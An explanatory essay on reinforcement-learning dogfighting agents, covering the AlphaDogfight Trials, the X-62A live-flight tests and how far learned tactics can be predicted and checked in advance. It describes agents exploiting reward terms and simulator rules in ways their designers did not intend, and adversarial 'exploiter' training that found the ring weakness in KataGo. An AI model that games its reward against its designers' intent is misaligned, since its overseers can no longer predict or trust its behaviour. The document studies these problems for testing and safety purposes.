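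The test also covered only the selector. The three policies beneath it kept all their reward shaping, so version 10 was still far from an agent that learned from the score alone.

### Why PHANG-MAN broke off at 800 feet

PHANG-MAN's habit of ending its attack inside about 800 feet lost it a lot of potential damage under the damage rule. A perfect pass does 23 percent of its damage between 800 and 500 feet, which is only 12 percent of the length of the zone. An agent that stops shooting at 800 feet can kill in one pass only if the closing speed is below 968 feet per second, instead of 1,250. Meanwhile, an opponent that keeps its nose on the departing aircraft can go on doing damage, up to 0.23 of a full health bar at 1,250 feet per second. Falco often won with less health than that remaining.

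Pope and colleagues suspect that the tenfold health in training was the cause, and the damage rule shows how much difference it could have made. A perfect pass at 1,000 feet per second does 1.25 units of damage. That was a kill in the contest, but in training it took off only an eighth of the opponent's health, so the agent would have needed eight such passes.

The other cause they name, PHANG-MAN's lack of data on its opponent's health, was Lockheed's choice. The simulator supplied both aircraft's health, but the inputs Lockheed listed for PHANG-MAN include neither its opponent's health nor its own, which would have shown how close it was to losing. PHANG-MAN also got no extra reward for finishing off an opponent, so the hit that won a fight earned no more than any other hit from the same distance.

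The published gun rewards may be another cause. Under Equations 16 and 17 in the later version of the paper, the reward for hitting the opponent has dropped to about 2 percent of its peak at 800 feet, while the penalty for being hit is still close to its full value. An agent trained on these terms would receive almost nothing but penalty from a nose-to-nose exchange at that range, and would score better by turning away.

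This is inferred from the equations, and Lockheed's team did not propose it. It assumes the printed sign of the penalty is wrong, because the text clearly treats being hit as a loss. How much the effect mattered would depend on which policy was flying at the time, and the paper describes the aggressive shooter as earning more for close hits, which works against the effect.

The control-zone policy's penalty for getting too close applies only when the agent is behind its opponent, so it shouldn't affect a head-on pass, even though its threshold is exactly 800 feet. It could have an effect if the network carried over behavior it learned behind the opponent to head-on passes.

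Pope and colleagues say only that they suspect the tenfold health was the cause. Retraining the same agent with normal health, and then with a different distance term, would help separate these explanations. In each, Lockheed changed something to make learning easier, the change rewarded a different behavior, and nobody noticed in time.

### When the reward isn't quite the goal

The engineers who ran the trials knew this problem well. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping often encourages behavior that is "unintended or not in the spirit of the game". It can also keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the designer has already written part of the solution. They trained their own agent with curriculum learning, in which the agent masters an easier task first and moves toward the real one in stages. They think a good curriculum can make shaping unnecessary.

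Their warning fits PHANG-MAN's retreat much better than Falco's attack. The retreat was a mistake by the contest's own standard because it lost fights, whereas the attack won them. An agent trained only on the final score would also have been rewarded for the attack, and a curriculum would not have changed that. The attack conflicted with the wider purpose of the exercise, in which a pilot has to survive the debris and may have to fly home. The simulator's rules left those things out, so even careful design of the intermediate rewards could not have restored them by accident.

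Designers can deliberately write tactics into the reward. Selmonaj and colleagues based their fighting policy's reward on facing the opponent's tail and on the ammunition left. They also set the penalty for leaving the allowed area so high that an agent that shot down two opponents and then crossed the boundary would end with a negative total. An agent trained this way is less likely to charge head-on, but also less likely to discover that charging head-on works, which is the drawback DeMay and colleagues describe.

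Reward shaping remains common because training on outcomes alone is slow. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) cites an earlier team that trained agents for long-range combat on kills alone, but reports that this often makes exploration very inefficient and training unstable. Its own reward weights winning or losing at 0.3, a favorable angle and distance at 0.4, and avoiding missiles at 0.3. The simulator described in *BVR Sim* (2026) lets designers set each term's weight separately and plot its contribution to an agent's total reward. With a tool like that, Lockheed might have seen which term was causing the retreat at 800 feet, if someone had thought to look at that distance.

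Training can also give an agent expectations that nobody wrote into its reward. Falco had learned to fight alone and to open with a head-on pass. Darcey said that if Heron put Falco in a two-against-two fight, it might expect its human wingman to fly the same way. A human wouldn't, and then, he said, "Falco is going to have a problem".

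## What changed when learned agents flew a real F-16?

Falco had learned everything from one simulated F-16. A real jet gets lighter as it burns fuel, flies through gusts, and may respond to the stick a little sooner or later than its simulated copy. These differences, known as the sim-to-real gap, matter a lot to an agent that aims by pointing the whole aircraft. In a 9 g turn at 400 knots, an F-16's nose turns about 24 degrees a second, so it moves one degree, the aiming error the AlphaDogfight simulator allowed, in about 0.04 seconds. If a real jet responded that much later than the simulated one, an agent that didn't correct for the delay would miss.

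The X-62A, with a safety pilot aboard, let DARPA skip the small drones it had planned to fly first. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, then ACE's manager, said in DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this had saved a year or more.

### The first flights

The 12 flights that Edwards Air Force Base reported for December 2022 belonged to two programs. ACE's agents dogfought simulated opponents that were also AI agents. Agents from an Air Force Research Laboratory program fought a simulated adversary one-on-one beyond visual range. The X-62A maneuvered hard on these flights, but the weapons were simulated too.

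Four organizations supplied agents for ACE: EpiSci and PhysicsAI, which had competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials; the Johns Hopkins laboratory, which had run the trials; and Shield AI, which had since bought Heron Systems. Hefron said the team tested the agents from varying starting conditions and ran into no major issues, only "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He said this was to be expected in a move from virtual to live flight, but didn't specify the differences.

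The teams could at least respond to them quickly. Engineers swapped one program's agent for the other's in minutes. An official from the laboratory's program said that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. The official credited the X-62A's automatic shutoff for this speed. Because the shutoff doesn't depend on the agent, engineers can try a policy that nobody fully understands.

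ACE also studied whether pilots trust an agent enough to leave the dogfight to it and concentrate on managing the larger battle. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew two-seat L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that measured their physiological responses. Such measurements can show that a pilot is at ease, but they are not evidence that the agent is safe.

### Meeting a crewed F-16

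Between December 2022 and September 2023, the ACE team flew 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024). Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said the team had uploaded changes while the jet waited to take off and had switched between versions of the same agent in the air (Defense One, *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024).

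We can judge from the 100,000 lines of code how fast the engineers worked, but not how much the agents' behavior changed, because retraining can alter every setting in an agent's network without anyone editing code.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose runs in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. This order makes sense for safety, because the F-16's pilot largely controls the distance until the agent starts attacking, and neither side has much time to fix a mistake in a nose-to-nose run.

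The 1,200 miles per hour figure is almost certainly the two aircraft's combined speed. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that they flew at Mach 2, which is probably a garbled version of the same figure, since an F-16 can't dogfight at twice the speed of sound. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in 1.1 seconds.

That is close for a test with people aboard, but Falco's winning attack depended on getting much closer. Under the AlphaDogfight damage rule, an attacker with perfect aim that stayed at least 2,000 feet away would spend 0.57 seconds in the weapon engagement zone at this speed and do 0.11 damage. It would need nine such passes to destroy an undamaged opponent, while Falco often needed one or two.

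The flights kept one of the simulator's main simplifications, which was giving the agent its opponent's position. The War Zone's *New Radar Sought To Help X-62A Test Jet Take Next Leap* reports that the two aircraft sent each other their positions and other "state information" throughout, primarily for safety. The agent therefore didn't have to find its opponent or judge its distance, which would be difficult with the aircraft's own sensors. A radar in the nose covers only a cone in front of the aircraft, and cameras that look in every direction don't measure depth well.

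Valpiani defended this as normal test practice, in which engineers isolate one variable before adding the next. Even with "perfect state data", he said, the team found "many deviations, many differences from the simulation environments", The War Zone reported. His remark is more informative than Hefron's about the first flights because the agent had good information about its opponent, so poor sensing can't explain most of the differences. Valpiani didn't say what caused them, but the likely causes are the handling of the real jet and the behavior of the human pilot in the other one.

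Hefron said that the simulations had contained no rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, and that the team added these rules before the live flights. An agent trained without them might have learned tactics that would damage a real F-16.

### Rules, interventions and wins

When Hefron and Valpiani took questions from reporters in April 2024, they described the September dogfights mainly as a test of whether learned agents could fly safely, and they talked more about the rules than about the fighting.

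The simulator had let both Falco and Banger ignore the training rules. For the X-62A, the team developed ways to train agents to follow those rules and to test whether they did. The Defense Department's summary, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, also lists collision avoidance, limits on how the aircraft may fly, weapon engagement zones and "clear avenues of fire", which presumably means nothing else is in the way of a shot. DARPA said the agents broke no training rules during the campaign, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

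Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes the company's aim as near-zero safety violations. One of its criteria for stopping a fight was a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the AlphaDogfight hard deck.

If the ACE rules resembled those for Navy student pilots, they prohibited Falco's head-on gun attack. The nose-to-nose runs of September 2023 would then have tested how an agent passes an opponent and what it does next, but could not have tested whether the attack works in a real aircraft.

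Kohler reports that during the dogfights the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent, and Hefron said they hadn't needed to take control during the build-up either. This is good evidence that the agents didn't do anything alarming, but the X-62A can also disengage an agent automatically, and the officials didn't say how often that happened.

Twenty-one flights is also a small sample. If an agent needs a takeover on a fraction *p* of its flights, the chance of 21 flights in a row without one is (1 − *p*)²¹, which is still about 5 percent when *p* is 13 percent. A record of 21 flights without a takeover is therefore compatible with needing one on as many as one flight in eight. Each flight included several tests, so the rate per fight would be lower. But the software kept changing, so the early flights are weaker evidence about the agents that flew the later ones.

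Valpiani said that trust in ACE meant "compliance with these well-codified norms" and achieving the objectives of the fight. That is a weaker standard than the predictability Javorsek had wanted, because an agent can follow every rule and still fight in a way that surprises its designers. Valpiani said this had come up, with "some behaviors that are different than what we expect to see". He gave no examples, so it's unclear whether he meant a new tactic or an odd way of flying a familiar one.

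The officials also wouldn't say who won. Hefron cited national security in withholding the win ratios, and added that asking who won didn't capture what the team was testing. He did say the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation.

Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had been less guarded the previous December, when he said after a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed aircraft that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". It isn't clear whether he meant the live flights, simulations or both, and "the way they structured the test" could refer to many things, such as starting positions and the data link.

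Kendall's explanation was that a good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to react, while an AI takes a microsecond. This is hard to reconcile with Falco's win over Lockheed's agent, which issued commands five times as often as Falco did. Quick reactions probably help a machine against a human, but they don't explain how the agents on the X-62A fought.

The public record shows learned agents flying within rules, and it reveals almost nothing about which tactics they found.

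### Flying on live sensors

The flights continued in 2024, and Kendall rode in the front seat on May 2 (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*). The tests had moved beyond gunfights by February 2026, when Lockheed Martin announced that one of its agents had flown missile-evasion maneuvers on the X-62A (Army Recognition, *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*).

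Two months later the Test Pilot School addressed the largest simplification remaining from the dogfights. In a project called HAVE HEAT, the X-62A carried an infrared search-and-track pod, which finds other aircraft by their heat. An agent used the pod's live data to steer toward a crewed T-38 jet trainer. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the agent completed 27 intercepts, each requiring it to reach a suitable position relative to the target, over eight flights. The company says the infrared data was classified.

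A spokesman for the test wing at Edwards told Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that the agent both flew and locked onto the target in HAVE HEAT, whereas people had done the locking in the earlier dogfights. An infrared sensor gives off no signal that could warn the target, but it measures direction much better than distance. Falco's gun had depended on both, and its simulator had supplied them exactly.

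HAVE HEAT was still a much easier problem than a dogfight. Lockheed's announcement covers steering into position, with no exchange of fire, and doesn't describe the T-38 as trying to escape. It reports the 27 successes but not the number of attempts. The flights show that an agent can act on real sensor data, which nobody had shown with the X-62A before, but not how well it would do so against an opponent that fought back.

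A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested whether engineers could add outside developers' technology to the aircraft. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler describes an agent from an outside developer, new safety rules to keep an aircraft within its operator's limits, and an added chip to process sensor data. The X-62A's onboard computer has an open architecture, so such parts can connect to it through common interfaces.

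The outside agent flew under the name HAVE BALLDROP and came from an Air Force Research Laboratory program called xFACTOR, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a test wing statement from October. The account calls it the first agent on the X-62A from a developer outside the program's traditional main contractors. That is puzzling, because small companies such as EpiSci and PhysicsAI had flown agents on the jet in 2022. Perhaps they count as contractors in the statement because they already worked for DARPA.

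The X-62A is now open to more developers. The Air Force had planned to choose three research projects for the 2027 and 2028 fiscal years and received more than 30 proposals. Engineers are also fitting a new radar to the aircraft. Installation and some limited flights are due by the end of 2026, with fuller tests early in 2027.

The VENOM program also extends this testing to six other F-16s, which Hefron said in 2024 would be able to "sense the environment around them" in ways that the X-62A could not. DARPA announced VENOM tests in July 2026 but has not described any fight against another aircraft in them, so they are a milestone for the equipment but provide little evidence about tactics.

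### What each kind of test can show

Simulation and flight answer different questions, and the conditions of the best-known tests make it hard to carry a conclusion from one to another.

| | Falco against Banger, 2020 | X-62A against an F-16, 2023 | HAVE HEAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Pilot in a simulator | Pilot in a real F-16 | Crewed T-38 |
| Agent's task | Win a gunfight | Fly defensive, offensive and nose-to-nose sets | Intercept the target |
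| Information about the opponent | Perfect, from the simulator | Data link between the aircraft | Live infrared sensor |
| People on the agent's aircraft | None | Two | Pilots aboard |
| Main rules | Hard deck | Training rules and other safety limits | Not public |
| Published result | 5-0 to Falco | Win ratios withheld | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

The simulator is a much better place to discover tactics. Falco trained on at least 1.3 million fights, and nobody could have flown even a thousandth of that number in real jets between December 2022 and September 2023. A simulated agent can also crash and try again, so it can learn that a reckless attack works. The public could also watch Falco's fights.

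Flight is better at exposing simulator errors. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, told Fortune that until you fly, "it's all guesswork". The teams feed the flight data back into the simulator, so each flight can improve the next round of training. Flying would also help with Javorsek's worry that an agent might win by exploiting a digital artifact, because a trick that depends on a software error should stop working in the air.

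But flight can only test the parts of a fight that people are willing to perform. A mock dogfight between real F-16s still leaves out bullets and debris, which might have made Falco's attack much less attractive. Nobody fires the gun, so a computer or a person has to decide what would have been a hit.

The people aboard also affect the results. They make the test possible because they can shut the agent off, but their presence is also a strong reason to forbid the riskiest maneuvers. An outsider can't tell whether an agent on the X-62A stays 2,000 feet away because of its training, a limit on the test or a choice by the pilot in the other aircraft. An agent with the same policy might fight quite differently on an uncrewed aircraft with different limits.

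### Beyond visual range

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) program will make the comparison even harder, because it will move the VENOM jets on to team fights beyond visual range.

At that range, an agent can't rely on the opponent to send its position, the way the opposing F-16 did in 2023. It has to work from sensor readings that may be late, wrong or missing, and guess what the other side has detected. It also has to coordinate with other aircraft, which people or other agents may be flying. Tactics may depend as much on what each side believes as on where the aircraft are. Observers on the ground could watch every turn without understanding why an agent made it.

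Valpiani, who ran AIR until July 2026, said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern warfare and whether it could be trusted there. DARPA says the program will work on the "speed and predictivity of model development" while it expands flight tests to several aircraft at once. With more aircraft and less certain information, the number of possible situations grows much faster than the number of flights, so most of what anyone learns about these agents before they fight will have to come from simulation.

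## How far can learned tactics be predicted before use?

How much people can learn from a simulation in advance depends on what they want to predict, such as an agent's control commands at each moment, the kind of tactic it will use, how often it will break a limit like the hard deck, or whether it will win. For example, spectators of the AlphaDogfight final could predict Falco's opening move against Banger but not its individual stick movements.

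These questions also need different evidence. The policy is fixed after training, so an engineer can give it a situation and read off the commands. The kind of tactic an agent learns depends on what works well under the reward and in the simulator, and on what training happens to find. Estimating how often an agent breaks a limit requires counting violations over many fights. The result of a fight depends as much on the opponent as on the agent, so tests against other opponents are a weak guide to it.

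### Rounding errors that reversed fights

Pope and colleagues at Lockheed Martin found that PHANG-MAN's exact commands were hard to predict even in simulation. When they ran the agent on a different type of graphics processor from the one it had trained on, the same starting position sometimes led to a different winner. With the same network, inputs and software, the outputs differed by about one part in a million between the two processors. The team suspects that the processors round numbers differently, but did not confirm this.

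A difference of a millionth of a stick movement doesn't matter by itself, but it could grow because the agent gave commands 50 times a second, and each command slightly changed the situation that determined the next one. A gunfight magnifies such differences because an aircraft does no damage if its nose is a fraction of a degree too far off target. PHANG-MAN's design may have made this worse. Its selector gave control to whichever of the three policies it scored highest, so when two scores were nearly tied, a rounding error could change which policy it chose.

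To fix the problem, Lockheed discarded the digits in which the processors disagreed. The team trained every policy with inputs cut off after six decimal places and commands after two, so commands of 0.437102 and 0.437103 both became 0.43. The coarser commands didn't obviously hurt the agent, since the version Lockheed entered in the final used them and scored best in the team's tests.

The fix can't be perfect, because two nearly equal commands can still fall on either side of a cutoff. For example, 0.429999 becomes 0.42 and 0.430000 becomes 0.43. With cutoffs 0.01 apart, an error of a millionth should cause this for about one value in 10,000. PHANG-MAN set four controls 50 times a second, which makes 200 values a second, so two processors would disagree about once every 50 seconds. A ten-second fight would usually be identical on both, but a five-minute fight almost never would. This is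 a rough estimate, not Lockheed's, and a single difference of 0.01 may not change who wins.

Gusts and sensor errors in real flight are far larger than a millionth, so nobody can predict an agent's exact commands over a whole dogfight. But a tactic can stay the same when the commands change, so the more practical problem is that test results depend on the processor as well as the network. A team that tests an agent on a laboratory computer has to repeat some of the tests on the jet's computer.

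### Reading the reward and the simulator

The easiest way to predict the kind of tactic an agent will learn is to read the rules before training starts. A reviewer can list what earns points, what loses points and what the simulator leaves out, then ask how a pilot who cared only about points would fight. For Falco, the damage formula and the apparent lack of any penalty for collisions were enough to suggest the head-on attack.

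This shows which tactics would be effective, but not which of them agents will learn in training. Falco and PHANG-MAN, for example, fought differently under the same damage rule. The important rule is also much easier to identify after seeing the result.

A recent experiment with small drones shows roughly how far tactics can be predicted from training rewards. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, trained a pursuer and an evader in a simulated arena six meters square and three meters high. The pursuer earned reward for closing the distance while keeping the evader inside a cone ahead of the pursuer's nose, and the evader earned reward for the opposite. One could predict from these rewards that the evader would try to get behind the pursuer.

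Against a scripted pursuer that always turned straight toward its target, the evader dashed behind the pursuer, slowed down until the pursuer began to turn, and then circled just outside the cone. The reward has no term for slowing down, so a reviewer would have had to know how slowly the pursuer turned to predict that step.

The same dash appeared when the team ran the policy on real quadrotors without retraining it. It probably helped that the simulator had included delays of 45 milliseconds in thrust and 30 in turning, with random variation. The real drones also moved rapidly from side to side, which broke the pursuer's view. Tang and colleagues illustrate these tactics with individual flights and don't report how often each occurred, so the flights show only what kinds of tactics appeared. An external camera system tracked both drones, much as a data link supplied positions in the X-62A's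 2023 dogfights.

Testing a tactic in a second simulator might reveal errors in the first that its builders don't know about and that can't be found by inspecting it. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) describes F-16 agents trained with the same open-source flight model as the AlphaDogfight arena and then connected to VR-Forces, a simulator that defense organizations use. The link can send an agent's commands to VR-Forces, which then computes how the aircraft moves. A tactic that stops working there may have depended on a quirk of the first simulator. The paper doesn't report such a comparison, as the team built the link so that people could fly with and against the agents.

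### Counting simulated fights

Falco's 5-0 win over Banger shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that its win rate against him in that simulator was above about 55 percent. An agent with a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win five in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions, starts at 48 percent and so includes an even match. The score understates the evidence for Falco, because Banger never got a shot at it, but Banger was also still learning.

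Rates are even harder to estimate for events that haven't happened. After *n* fights in a row without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is roughly 3/*n*, by the same reasoning that gave about 13 percent for the X-62A's 21 flights. Supporting a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a violation, or over a century at the pace of those first flights.

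Simulation makes it possible to test for much smaller rates. Showing that an event's rate is below one in a million takes three million fights in which it never occurs. Even if every fight lasted the full 300 seconds, that would be about 28 years of simulated flying, less than the 31 years of experience that Heron's Darcey said Falco had.

Engineers can run fewer test fights by starting more of them where trouble is likely. Suppose that 2 percent of fights begin near the hard deck and that fights beginning higher never break it. Then 3,000 fights from low starts without a violation would support an upper limit on the violation rate of 0.1 percent for those starts and 0.002 percent overall. Random sampling would need 150,000 fights without a violation to support the same overall limit. The assumption that fights beginning higher never break the hard deck needs its own tests, because a fight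 can start high and end low.

All these limits assume the same agent fights every time, but the ACE team kept changing the X-62A's software. If the last version had made only three of the 21 flights, its clean record would rule out only rates above 63 percent. To count the earlier flights, we have to assume the changes didn't make the agent less safe. That assumption isn't absurd, since engineers usually change software to improve it, but it is a judgment about their work and doesn't come from the flight record.

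Lockheed's test results show how hard it is to check this. Version 9a of PHANG-MAN lost 3 of its 300 test fights by dropping below the hard deck, and version 9b, after one more day of training, lost none that way. From version 11a to 11b, these losses rose from none to 3 after the extra day. Differences this small could easily be chance, so 300 fights can't show whether a day's training made an agent safer or more dangerous. An agent with no such losses in 300 fights could still have a loss rate of up to about 1 percent. The rate could be even higher, because Lockheed used 50 starting positions for each opponent and flew each from both sides, so the fights weren't fully independent.

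Determining which side is better in a close contest also takes many games. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of agents for a digital card game, puts the uncertainty in a win rate at about 3 percentage points either way over 1,000 games. The researchers fixed the number of games in advance. A tester who instead stops when the score looks good can report an advantage that doesn't exist.

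Simulating more fights doesn't help if the simulator is wrong, because even three million fights without a violation put an upper bound only on the violation rate in the simulator.

The choice of opponents also limits the conclusion. Selmonaj, Del Rio and their colleagues report that their agents won 80 percent of simulated ten-against-ten fights. The enemy aircraft had three fixed behaviors: they attacked 40 percent of the time, sought a position behind an opponent 40 percent of the time, and fled 20 percent of the time. The win rate is weak evidence of how the agents would do against enemies that fight any other way. Similarly, PHANG-MAN's results against Lockheed's test opponents had given little warning of its heavy loss to Falco.

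An average failure rate is almost meaningless against an opponent who adapts. Suppose an agent has a single weakness that shows up in one of every 1,000 ordinary fights. An enemy who discovers it will try to create the situation that exposes it every time, and could win nearly every fight against an agent that looked 99.9 percent reliable.

### Searching for an opponent that wins

Researchers can find such weaknesses before an agent is used by freezing it and training a new opponent, called an adversary or exploiter, solely to beat it. The best-known results come from Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's groups by surrounding them.

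KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned largely by playing itself and is far better than any human in ordinary play. Researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won 97 percent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but amateurs could easily beat the adversary, according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

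The adversary won by getting KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo misjudged how vulnerable rings were. Human players can learn to use the trick themselves, and can easily learn to defend against it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether training could remove the weakness. KataGo's developer had already added training games that began from ring positions. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. They trained new attackers after each defense. The table gives the attackers' win rates. Visits are the number of positions KataGo examined before each move, and KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits.

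| Defended version | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift", which doesn't use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
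| After nine rounds | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

The last figure comes from the team's project page, *Iterated adversarial training*, which shows that the defense helped. An attack that usually won against a fast-playing KataGo almost always failed against a slower one, and KataGo reliably beat the earlier attackers it had trained against. But it did not learn the general idea. The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to answer, and training them took much less computing than the defense had. The new attacker in the last two rows needed less than 5 percent of the computing that went into the defended version.

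The researchers also replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness. An agent that plays only against an equal that plays the same way may never explore some situations, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works in every game it plays but fails on rings.

The weakness may still exist. In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who once lost to the program AlphaGo, said that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said this on a livestream and it isn't a test, but it fits the experiments.

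### Why self-play doesn't guarantee robustness

In theory, self-play should produce an agent that nobody can exploit. Mathematicians have proved that idealized versions of self-play approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss and both start equal, an agent playing such a strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

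Real training falls short of the ideal. For example, if an agent plays rock-paper-scissors against its latest copy, and that copy favors rock, the agent learns paper, then scissors, then rock again, and never learns to mix all three. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as overfitting to a single opponent and forgetting how to beat past ones. In every plain self-play run of Tang and colleagues' drone experiment, the pursuer ended up keeping the evader in view more than 90 percent of the time because the evader had stopped finding ways to escape.

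League training like Heron's reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fighting-game agents that each faced an exploiter trained against a frozen copy of itself. The exploiters beat league-trained agents in about 94 percent of games. Tang's team also found that concentrating on the hardest opponents left its agents slightly more vulnerable to simple scripted ones.

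Win rates between agents may not show how easily each one can be exploited. In the card-game study, closely matched agents were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although the researchers trained that opponent only once for each defense. A tournament like the AlphaDogfight Trials would have ranked those agents as about equal.

Heron's 102-agent league made Falco much harder to surprise than an agent trained against a single copy of itself. But none of the opponents in its 213-16 record could train against a frozen Falco for weeks. Lockheed trained PHANG-MAN with 30 different opponents as well as self-play, but Pope and colleagues don't describe training any of them to beat the finished agent. Lockheed's low-level policies took up to a month to train on a large cloud computer. If attacking them took 5 to 26 percent of the computing used to train them, as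 the Go attacks did, it would have taken between a day and a half and about eight days.

The comparison with Go has limits. An opponent can't put an F-16 into any position it likes, and an agent with steadier aim will win many fights whatever the opponent plans. But a Go program still failed, even though Go is a slow game with exact information. An enemy might not need a copy of the agent to find its weaknesses, since researchers found that many different Go programs shared the ring weakness.

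A single exploiter also tends to find a single weakness. Most of Tseng's attackers rediscovered the ring, and the team found the "gift" attack by starting training from an earlier adversary that had not yet learned the ring. Other methods search more widely. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) describes a search for many different ways to beat an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which searches for situations that make an agent fail and is faster because it doesn't train an opponent.

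Testers can also take options away from the agent. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary blocked some of the moves of agents that had learned small games, mainly simplified poker, through self-play. Blocking well-chosen moves did much more harm than blocking random ones, and the agents did not recover with more training. A dogfighting agent could similarly lose options if its aircraft were damaged or a safety system blocked some of its commands.

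None of these searches can prove that an agent has no weaknesses, because a search that finds nothing may just have been too short. A search that does find a weakness proves that the version it tested has one.

### Explaining what a policy does

Engineers can also try to describe a policy in terms that a pilot would understand. The most common approach in air combat is to design the agent so that its structure helps explain its behavior. Pope and colleagues could plot which of PHANG-MAN's three policies was in control throughout a fight. Selmonaj and colleagues train separate "fight" and "escape" policies under a commander that chooses between them, partly so that people can analyze each part.

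A wingman who knows that an agent is in "escape" can expect it to leave the fight. But the name describes what the designers trained the policy to do, which may differ from what it does. Lockheed's "conservative" shooter avoided gunfire from all distances equally, which made it, in Pope and colleagues' words, "a relatively aggressive evader". A log of the selector's choices would have recorded which policy was in control when PHANG-MAN broke off its attacks at 800 feet, but not why it broke off.

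A designer can make the labels more reliable by limiting what the agent can do. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses only three low-level policies, to engage, attack and defend, because the researchers argue that real combat favors simplicity and robustness over a wide variety of actions. The engage policy seeks a position behind an enemy, as a human pilot would. This makes the broad tactic easier to predict, though the attack policy can still learn its own way to destroy the enemy.

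Other methods explain a policy after training. *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) applies such methods to a simulated fighter. One general method measures which inputs, such as distance or the opponent's angle, most affect a command. This can show when an agent is reacting to something irrelevant, but it explains only one of a fight's thousands of decisions at a time.

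Another method is to train a simpler model, such as a short list of if-then rules, to imitate the policy, and then read the simpler model. If the copy agrees with the original on 95 percent of decisions and the agent makes ten a second, they disagree about once every two seconds, and those disagreements may include the agent's most important decisions. The card-game researchers found that closely imitating an agent's moves did not directly produce equal playing strength, so even a faithful copy can be a poor guide to how the original fights.

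Explanations are also weakest for the unusual situations that matter most here. Someone who summarized KataGo's play from its ordinary games would have had no reason to mention rings of stones.

### Was the surprise avoidable?

The behavior of the AlphaDogfight agents gives considerable support to the view that people are surprised by learned tactics mostly because they have not examined the reward and the simulator. Falco's attack and PHANG-MAN's retreat probably came from the damage rule and the training setup, and identifying these causes did not require a new theory of machine learning.

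The opposite view is that surprise is inherent in open-ended search, because the purpose of the search is to find things its designers didn't think of. Go is the best example. Its rules are short and a simulator can reproduce the game exactly, yet examining the rules would not have shown that KataGo misjudged rings of stones. The reward wasn't at fault either, because KataGo lost whenever its ring was captured.

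These views fit different kinds of surprise. Anyone could in principle work out from the rules that they rewarded Falco's attack. PHANG-MAN's retreat lost fights in the contest but probably made sense under the altered rules used in its training, so a reviewer would have had to read those rules too. KataGo's weakness was a mistake under every set of rules it trained on. It survived because of which positions came up in billions of moves of self-play, and only a search could find it.

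Even the first kind gets harder to predict as the game becomes more complex. For simple chases, differential game theory, which Rufus Isaacs began applying to pursuit in the 1950s, can give each side's best strategy. Tang and colleagues point out that exact solutions become intractable for the full motion of an aircraft. The estimate for Falco was possible because a head-on pass is nearly a straight line. No comparably simple calculation exists for a team fight beyond visual range, where each side acts on what it believes the other has detected.

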